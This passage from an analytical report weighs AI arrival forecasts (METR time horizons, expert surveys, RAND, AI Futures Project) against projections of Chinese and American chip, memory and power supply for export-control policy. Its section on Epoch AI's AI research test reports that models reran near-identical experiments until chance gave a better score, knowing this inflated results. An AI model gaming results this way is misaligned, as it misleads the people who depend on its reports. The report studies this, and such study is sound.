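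Naam (2026) makes the most severe version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared time horizons that he projected from an index of benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI work inside their own companies. For the same models at 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He projected a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model of September 2026, compared with a central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

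Part of that gap comes from the projection, since METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50% success and its 80% figure must be well below that. But even a fraction of the gap would matter. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which at 3.6 months each would put real work 18 months behind the benchmark. This assumes that horizons on both grow equally fast, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Epoch AI's own experience also suggests that real work lags behind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

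The September 2027 date is therefore a reasonable estimate for well-specified software tasks with checkable results, but it would be a poor one for a month of work by a manager, a diplomat or a research director.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Researchers can survey people directly about general AI, whereas a trend in software tasks is only a proxy for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, reviews the main surveys. Answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, by 2047. In the same survey, the median answer for the full automation of labour was 2116.

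The researchers expected 69 years to pass between machines beating people at every task and machines being able to do every job. The two should be close together, because jobs are made up of tasks. Some of the gap may reflect a considered view that employers, laws and customers would hold automation back, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, but it is hard to believe that all of it does. Even with the same definition, asking the question differently shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years.

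The answers also change quickly. A year earlier, the median had been 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation. Median dates that move 13 and 48 years in one year can hardly rest on firm knowledge of what remains to be done. Sarma and colleagues also mention an older pattern, based on limited data, in which forecasters put general AI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked.

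One of the researchers' forecasts already appears to have been much too late. In December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences forecast when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. By his account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This error is a good reason not to treat 2047 as the sober alternative to AI companies' dates, though it doesn't mean that 2047 is also 28 years too late, because mathematics suits current training methods unusually well.

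Tournaments try to improve on surveys by choosing people with a record of accuracy and having them explain their forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters (people who had done unusually well at predicting events) and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how the participants spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and discussing their reasons in stages. According to Sarma and colleagues, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI at the end, which suggests that people can discuss the same arguments for months and still expect different dates.

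The institute's newer panel, LEAP, surveys its members regularly. Its median expert expected AI to matter about as much as a "technology of the century" by 2040. A median doesn't show how widely the experts disagree. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

Between 2020 and early 2026, the median date for general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, moved from about 2070 to about 2033. Such sites must settle each question by a test that anyone can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that these tests set a lower bar than most definitions of general AI, which makes the dates earlier.

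### Why RAND gives no date

Sarma and colleagues reviewed all these forecasts, along with models that compare the growth of computing power with estimates of what a human-level system would need. In 2020, one such model gave a median of about 2050, and versions with newer data give about 2030. They concluded that dates had moved earlier under every method, which strengthens the evidence for earlier arrival, but they declined to name a date of their own because "such precision would be misleading".

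Their main reason is that nobody has been able to check the methods. Forecasters become well calibrated by making many predictions and seeing how they turn out, but general AI has not yet arrived. The benchmarks that might serve as intermediate tests often become too easy within two years. Few people outside the groups that built the influential models have tested them. Differing definitions explain part of the disagreement, but the authors found that people with similar training in the same organisation who looked at the same data still reached very different conclusions.

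GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the report's text. The human authors directed, checked and revised it, and say they corrected invented citations and overconfident claims. The judgments are theirs, but the report synthesizes published work and adds no new measurements.

They advise governments to treat forecasts like military contingencies. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and agencies should likewise have a plan for general AI within a few years even if they think it unlikely. They also recommend that governments be able to change these plans as evidence comes in, with triggers for reassessment set in advance. One proposed trigger is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and another is the automation of more than half of AI research.

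METR's trend gives a rough date for the software trigger of two working weeks. That is 80 hours, or 1.6 doublings from 27 hours. At the recent pace, models would reach that length in about May 2027, and at the slower pace in October 2027, though only with 50% success. A government that took RAND's advice in early 2026 would have had little more than a year to prepare its response.

The paper also suggests matching each policy to the evidence that matters for it. Security measures should follow what AI can do, because a dangerous capability can have effects before many people use it. Policies for workers can wait for signs in the labour market. Support for innovation should continue whatever the forecast. Forecasts would be more useful to officials if they showed how the date would change under different policies.

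The debate over export controls lacks that last kind of forecast, and RAND's report, which excludes comparisons between countries from its scope, does not supply one. The report gives governments reason to prepare for an early arrival, but no basis for saying that the United States must secure its lead by 2028 or any other year.

### What counts as arrival

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines AI milestones by what a leading AI company would choose, which is less vague than "general AI". An automated coder exists when the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines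 Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

The dates look like this when set beside the event each one refers to:

| Event | Source of the date | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long software tasks half the time | METR's trend, November 2026 | 2027–2028 |
| A company prefers automated researchers to the best human team | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 |
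| AI passes Metaculus's tests for general AI | Metaculus median, early 2026 | about 2033 |
| Machines outperform people at every task | Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Differences in definition explain only part of the spread, because the later dates in the table also come from older forecasts. The cleanest comparison is between the two survey answers, which come from the same survey in the same year.

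Even a precise definition leaves room for judgment, because a forecaster who uses METR's trend to predict when an automated coder will arrive must decide how long a time horizon it would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of work to one, at 80% success, because he was impressed by the new model Claude Opus 4.6. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers.

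Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. First, a capability exists, probably inside one company. Then firms and agencies build it into their work. It measurably changes productivity, employment or national power only after that. A computer scientist who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

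In the contest between the United States and China, the relevant stage depends on what a government fears. An AI that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks could matter as soon as it exists, while a decisive economic advantage would come only at the last stage. The deadline for chip controls would be 2025 or 2026 if AI arrives in 2027, and 2031 or 2032 if it arrives in 2033. An official who bases the urgency on the earliest date but the consequences on a later stage is combining two different forecasts.

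### How close AI is to automating its own research

Among these events, the automation of AI research matters most for forecast dates because it could make every later event arrive sooner. Better AI would speed up the research that produces better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a direct test of whether models can do AI research on their own.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models had to invent a new method for the later stages of training. The benchmark was a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper. Each got 3,000 hours of processing time on advanced chips and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide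 what to try next.

Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but the researchers credited it with 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still failed to match the human method, so they had difficulty implementing a known idea as well as finding a new one.

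Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", but that progress has been exceptionally fast. The test covers only one problem, and the researchers chose a human method that had worked, whereas human researchers also spend months on ideas that fail. A typical human team with the same budget might not have matched the paper either. The false reporting is harder to discount, because a company that has to check every result saves much less time.

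A month later, after 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, METR reached a conclusion that at first seems to contradict this one. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's estimates that the company's models have gained about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests since October 2025, up from about 15 before. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, though other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

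Lifland and colleagues combined these figures into a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI, which was their main reason for moving their date to 2027. That is a lot to base on evidence that outsiders can't inspect. A note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR itself calls the 80% share a guess.

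METR and Epoch AI can both be right, because speeding up researchers is much easier than replacing them. If AI did part of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a speed-up of 1.7 would mean that people still did 1/1.7, or about 59%, of the original work. AI that writes code and runs experiments could produce that speed-up while failing at whole projects like the one Epoch AI set.

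Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A doubling of speed without any obvious shortage of computing power rules out the view that such a shortage would block acceleration from the start. A shortage could still block it later, when many more automated researchers are competing for the same chips. In that case, the country with more chips would keep an advantage after both had automated their researchers, so the arrival of automated researchers would not by itself settle the contest.

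### The record of past forecasts

Todd scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were also too slow. Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was among its more optimistic members, and his own numbers fell short as well:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
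|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most of the panel) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

He attributes his errors partly to uncertainty about the trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster growth would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old rate and the new one, but growth continued at the new rate.

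Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the year-end results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for a computer-use test was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. The forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Survey respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd did by the end of 2026, so underestimation was common but not universal.

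Ajeya Cotra's experience shows that a forecaster can misjudge her own accuracy. Early in 2026, she predicted that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, and she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November, METR's highest figure was 27 hours, close to her original prediction, though measured on harder tasks.

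However, several prominent forecasts have already missed their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which did not appear, and AI agents did not join the workforce that year in the way Sam Altman had predicted. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site deliberately collects the "loudest" ones, but careful forecasters have had to move their dates too. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

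The two records are consistent because they concern different people and different events. Researchers and superforecasters started with late dates and have been moving them earlier, while the most confident company leaders started with very early dates and have had to move them later. If general AI arrives in 2030, Musk's 2025 will have been too early and the survey's 2047 too late. Forecasters' underestimates were also mostly of test scores and revenue. A model can go from 2% to 94% on a mathematics benchmark and still lack something needed to replace an employee, such as judgment about what to work on or honesty about a failed experiment. Most forecasters also expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

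Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. He based this rule on short forecasts, and it may not hold for longer ones. If it did, a leader's "two years" would mean two to six years. A government that hears "two years" could then have anywhere from no time to five years left to decide on chip controls.

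## Projections of chips, computing power and electricity

Analysts use chip production to estimate which country will have the computing power to build and run transformative AI, and they disagree much less than forecasters do about when it will arrive. In 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will probably produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and the detailed projections show no catch-up by 2028 or 2030. One market-analysis firm does expect American export controls to stop constraining China in 2028. That is when the firm expects China to have enough chips, which could still be fewer than the United States has.

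### From chips to computing power

Analysts begin with one multiplication:

computing power produced = number of chips × performance per chip

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, defends this simple measure in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He thinks the total matters more than the quality of any single chip, because a company can link many weak chips into one system. When he worked on the question in government, officials assumed that linked chips lost no performance, an assumption that favours China.

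Because chips differ so much in processing power, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI, by the H100's speed. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is equivalent to about 0.5 H100s.

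An AI chip has two main parts, and either can limit output. The silicon logic die does the calculations, and its speed depends largely on how densely a factory can pack transistors onto it. TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into each square millimetre of Nvidia's dies as SMIC fits into Huawei's. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits beside the logic die and supplies it with data. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all advanced HBM, and the United States has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. Some pieces come out defective at every stage of production, and the yield is the share that works.

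### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million AI chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.59 each, and Nvidia's to 23 million, or 3.9 each. Nvidia therefore makes about four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as powerful:

(5.9 ÷ 1.5) × (3.9 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Epoch AI rounds this to a 25-fold gap. The estimates are uncertain, but even at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei, its share reaches only 6%.

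Much of Huawei's chip output still depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI matched each type of chip to the memory it needs, and the last two columns of the table below are calculated from Epoch's unit counts and chip speeds.

| Memory | Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 43% |
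| Foreign HBM from the stockpile | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 39% |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | 14% |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before the restriction took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share, which is its largest supply of HBM, in 2026. That would also end the supply of the older 910C, which uses the stockpiled HBM and is Huawei's fastest chip when measured in H100-equivalents, at about 0.8.

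Peak speed overstates how well Huawei's chips perform against Nvidia's, because Nvidia's more mature software gets more work out of each chip. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia when even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Huawei does better in memory bandwidth (the speed at which data reaches the logic die), which often matters more for running a finished model. Huawei's 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, but Epoch AI assumed it would also cost half as much, so the two would provide equal bandwidth per dollar.

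That assumption has not held up. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for a 950DT card, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Per dollar, a B300 at $40,000 offers nearly twice the bandwidth and about six times the processing power of a 950DT at that price.

Comparing Nvidia's output with Huawei's also doesn't show how much computing power each country has, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies use American chips that they bought legally, smuggled in or rent abroad. David Feith's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 was about a third of the country's computing power, which implies a total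 of about 2 million. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would add less than half of that total.

These imports help explain why Segal's figures for May 2025 show only a fivefold American lead in installed computing power, even though Nvidia's lead over Huawei in new production is 25-fold. If China had to rely on Huawei alone, its share of the world's computing power would fall towards Huawei's much smaller share of production.

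### Memory as the bottleneck until 2028

To estimate what Huawei could make without foreign HBM, Epoch AI started with the number of silicon wafers, the discs on which chips are made, that Chinese factories would use for HBM. CXMT, China's largest maker of this kind of memory, was using 5,000 wafers a month for it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used forecasts from the research firm SemiAnalysis that this would rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumed that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM would fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers grow. It also added the output of XMC, a much smaller maker, and allowed five months for a wafer to become a finished chip.

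On these assumptions Huawei's output rises from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028, when Nvidia's approaches 100 million. The gap narrows from almost 200-fold to about 100-fold. (The 25-fold gap for the same year, 2026, counts every source of memory, while the 200-fold gap counts only Chinese HBM.) Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors, how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more processing power its chips pair with each gigabyte:

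2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory makers are projected to eliminate most of the memory shortage in two years. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei per gigabyte of memory more than triples, so by 2028 Huawei's weaker chips matter nearly as much as the remaining shortage.

Epoch AI then tested how far more memory would help:

| Case | Year | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
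|---|---|---|---|
| All sources of memory | 2026 | 880,000 | under 4% |
| Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 120,000 | about 0.5% |
| Chinese HBM only | 2028 | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | 11 million | about 11% |
| Very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 2030 | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The smuggling case would involve more than $40 billion of memory in one year, which Epoch AI calls implausible. The 2030 case assumes that China's memory factories grow to 2 million wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million some analysts expect, and that Huawei keeps doubling its chips' performance with each generation. Even under these assumptions, Huawei would make less computing power in 2030 than Nvidia is making in 2026, putting it more than four years behind in output. Epoch AI calls this a rough calculation because Huawei has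 not published specifications for the chip it would be selling in 2030.

The Chinese-HBM baseline may be too low for 2027 and 2028 because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which account for more than two-fifths of Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans that it would keep making such chips. But in September 2026 Huawei said that its next chip would also come in two versions, a 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the 960PR uses slower memory, as the 950PR does, Huawei could make far more chips than its HBM supply allows. The effect on the comparison with Nvidia would still be small, because even ten times the 950PR's contribution in 2026 would be under 4% of Nvidia's projected output in 2028.

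The baseline may also be too high, because Chinese HBM seems to be arriving late. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making it in volume by late November 2026, so Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic for this year. According to a report in The Information, cited in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The report also quotes a Shenzhen broker who said the price of one HBM unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The broker is anonymous, but the price fits with what Reuters heard from other sources about Huawei's own price increases.

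### Why more memory would not be enough

Huawei's best chip in 2026 has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Nvidia is improving so fast that the performance gap is growing even though the lag in years stays about the same. Epoch AI expects the difference in peak speed to grow from about sevenfold in 2026 to 17.5-fold in 2027.

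That last figure depends heavily on release dates. It compares Nvidia's Rubin chip with the Ascend 950, but the 960 should be twice as fast as the 950, and Rubin's advantage over it is only about ninefold. McGuire expected the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei now plans to release the training version three quarters earlier. It also reports that Huawei admits it cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so an early release may not bring many.

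Huawei's deeper problem is that SMIC has no EUV machines. Huawei promises that the 970 will have four times the performance of the 950, but Epoch AI expects the process SMIC will probably use for it to increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain has to come from larger dies and more dies per package, which both make failures more likely and more expensive.

Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, a technique for stacking one layer of logic on top of another. It is starting with a phone chip in 2026 and plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030. By 2031 it wants two or more layers of older transistors to match the density of a single layer made with a far more advanced process. Phone chips are an easier place to start because they run cooler and are much smaller. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, yield falls exponentially with area:

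yield of a large die = (yield of a small die)^(large area ÷ small area)

Epoch AI's example is a 137 mm² phone die with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² AI die would yield 0.70^(800/137), or about 12%. A two-layer stack works only if both dies work, so about half of the phone stacks would succeed but only 1–2% of the large ones. A manufacturer can avoid much of this loss by testing dies before joining them, and Huawei could use smaller dies, as it already does in the 950. Even so, yield falls so steeply with die size that success in phones in 2026 is weak evidence for AI chips in 2030. Nvidia also plans to stack logic in 2028, with much denser layers.

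LogicFolding creates a deadline for Washington. The United States does not restrict exports of most bonding machines, which join two layers of a chip, and China is buying more of them. Chinese customers' share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from little more than a quarter in early 2025 to 45% at the end of the year. If controls on these machines took about four years to have a visible effect, as the EUV ban did, the government would have to impose them in 2026 to affect the first stacked Ascend chips in 2030. The machines China has already bought would weaken the effect.

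### McGuire's projection and the H200 sales

McGuire published an earlier projection in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. His central case used the high end of public estimates of Huawei's production, and his aggressive case doubled that figure. He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increase production by 50% in each of the next two years. The table compares his numbers with Epoch AI's later estimates.

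| Year | Huawei chips, McGuire's central case | Huawei chips, McGuire's aggressive case | Aggressive case as a share of Nvidia's computing power | Huawei chips, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | about 5% | 800,000 |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | about 4% | 1.5 million |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | about 2% | – |

McGuire's deliberately exaggerated figure for 2025 turned out to match Epoch AI's estimate. The US Commerce Department had put China's production that year at 200,000 chips, a quarter as many. An error this large is a reason to distrust precise counts of Chinese chips. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make than it seems, because Huawei was still using foreign memory and some of the nearly 3 million Ascend dies that TSMC had made for it in 2023 and 2024.

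The error also hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia. Doubling a share of under 3% gives about 5%, and in both of McGuire's cases the share then falls. For 2027, he assumes that Huawei sells only the 950. If half of its chips were 960s, the share in his aggressive case would rise from 2% to about 3%.

McGuire left out other chip designers, and including them would widen the American lead. He estimated that Google's chips for 2025 had 34% as much computing power as Nvidia's, while those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would come to about 12% of Huawei's in his aggressive case. In the ChinaTalk interview he also calculated what China would need to match Nvidia in 2027. He assumed Nvidia would make 7 to 8 million chips, each 26 times as powerful as Huawei's best, so Huawei would need to make about 200 million. With a 30% yield in fabrication, a 75% yield in packaging and half of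 its advanced wafers going to AI chips, China would need about 11 million wafers a year. TSMC makes about 17 million a year for all its customers. McGuire simplified by assuming that both companies would make only their best chips, which exaggerates the requirement, but correcting for this would not bring the number within China's reach by 2027.

Imports could change China's position much faster than its factories can. After the Trump administration decided to allow H200 sales, McGuire considered a case in which 3 million were exported in 2026. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so China would gain about 3 million H100-equivalents. McGuire thought China could not make that many in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's later estimate that Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would be under 1 million even in 2028 supports his view. If China's four largest internet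 companies had divided the 3 million H200s among themselves, each could have built a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating when McGuire wrote.

Actual sales were far below that. According to Feith, China had received no H200s by April 2026. The first deliveries had been made by late August, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the generation that includes the H200. It then stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

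Nvidia did not say how many chips it had sold, but in a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) valued an order of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or $23,500 each. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 100,000 chips. That is roughly 3% of the 3 million in McGuire's scenario, but nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese HBM in all of 2026. While domestic production is so small, decisions in Washington and Beijing about imports can affect China's computing power more in a given year than anything CXMT or SMIC does.

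### The case for 2028

*Escape Velocity* (2026), by the market-analysis firm Futurum, argues that China's AI industry will reach "escape velocity" in 2028, the point beyond which further American controls would not constrain what Chinese AI can do. Of the five areas it examines, it finds that China has already reached this point in electricity and research talent. It expects memory and processors to follow in 2027–2028 and software in 2028–2030. It also expects controls to remain effective for about 20 months from May 2026, or until around January 2028.

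The evidence for this is mainly revenue growth. CXMT's quarterly revenue rose about twentyfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, and Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI processors rose about fourteenfold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion. But revenue also rises when scarcity raises chip prices, and most of CXMT's revenue comes from ordinary memory. In the last of those quarters, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $48.4 billion, about ten times Huawei's AI processor revenue.

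Futurum's date depends on two technical forecasts, that SMIC will make 5 nm chips at a workable yield by late 2027 and that CXMT will have HBM4-generation memory by 2028. Both are fairly close to what Epoch AI expects. It thinks SMIC can get to roughly 5 nm with its older machines, and infers from Huawei's plans that Chinese memory will be somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028. The two disagree about quantity. SMIC's next process adds only a little density, and Epoch AI already assumes a more than threefold increase in CXMT's HBM wafers after 2026 in its 1% estimate for 2028. Futurum also wrote that CXMT was shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's finding that no Chinese company had HBM in volume by November.

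Futurum replies that China only needs chips good enough to compete with those already in use, not ones that match Nvidia's latest. That is a reasonable standard for many commercial uses, and the Ascend 970's specifications may meet it by the end of 2028. But export controls would still constrain China as long as its companies could use more American chips. If Huawei makes 1 million H100-equivalents that year, another 3 million from abroad would quadruple the supply.

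Later in the same essay, Futurum defines escape velocity differently, as the year in which the cumulative costs of denying China technology exceed the benefits. That year could come while controls still hold China back, for instance if American companies had lost too much business. The essay's other main source is an April 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which would earn more if Washington relaxed the controls. *Escape Velocity* makes a plausible case that China will have a working domestic industry by about 2028, but it does not show that the United States will have lost its lead in computing power by then.

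### Electricity

The United States is behind in the electricity needed to run chips. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about 5 gigawatts by 2027, and called for 50 gigawatts of new capacity for AI by the same year. In July, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) projected a 2-gigawatt site for 2027 and a 5-gigawatt site for 2028. It also projected that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts in total by 2028, half for training at several companies and half for running models for users.

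Within four months, the 5-gigawatt site had been delayed by a year and Anthropic had cut its projection for 2027 by more than half. The projected direction may still be right, but these changes show that such projections are unreliable for any single year. Futurum's much lower forecast puts AI data centres at 13.2 gigawatts in 2025 and 46.5 gigawatts in 2030, apparently worldwide, so the whole world would need less in 2030 than Anthropic thought the United States would need in 2028.

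Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, and tied the request to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic stand to gain from faster permits and federal support, though the national capacity figures do not depend on either company.

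Those figures overstate how much electricity China could give to AI. Capacity is the most a plant can produce, and much of China's new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night, while a training site needs steady power. The new capacity also has to supply the whole economy. Huang said in the April interview that China had data centres that were fully powered and "sitting completely empty". If he is right, more power stations would do little for Chinese AI until it has more chips. Cheap power does make weak chips more useful, because a company can afford to run more of them to match the results of fewer strong chips.

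For the United States, the delays matter more than the totals. Lehane wrote that critical grid equipment often takes more than two years to arrive, so a company that wants a site running by the end of 2028 would often have to order it by late 2026. Futurum estimates that a new grid connection in the main AI regions takes five to seven years, so a company would have to have applied between 2021 and 2023 to be connected in 2028. This is one reason companies are building gas and solar plants next to their data centres.

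The published totals are mostly planned capacity. In October 2025, Lehane put the planned capacity of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, at nearly 7 gigawatts, with six sites under way. Chip production gives a better idea of how much power companies have needed. If each Nvidia chip takes about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the 10.4 million chips produced in 2025 and 2026 need about 21 gigawatts worldwide. Anthropic wanted 50 new gigawatts in the United States alone by 2027, more than twice that worldwide total. The 2028 target is more plausible, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output of computing power to quadruple between 2026 and 2028.

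A power shortage could delay the first 5-gigawatt training site, and therefore the most capable American models, but is much less likely to erase the American lead over China. If half of Nvidia's 2026 chips sat unused for lack of electricity, the rest would still have about 13 times the computing power of Huawei's.

### Which years the projections support

These projections suggest that by around 2028 China will have enough memory that weak chips, rather than memory, will be its main constraint. Huawei hopes to start making stronger chips in 2030. The projections don't show China catching up in either year. They most strongly support 2026–2028 as a period when controls on chips and memory have an unusually large effect, because China's stockpile is running out and its domestic HBM production has barely started. A shipment of a few million chips would matter much less in 2030 if Chinese memory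 makers grow as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes.

Analysts who warn that the American lead will close by 2028 or 2030 must therefore mean something other than the lead in computing power. They may mean that controls will lose some of their force, as Futurum does, or that the United States has limited time to use its larger supply of computing power before the decisive capability arrives. They may also mean the gap between the two countries' best models, which could close even if the gap in chips does not.

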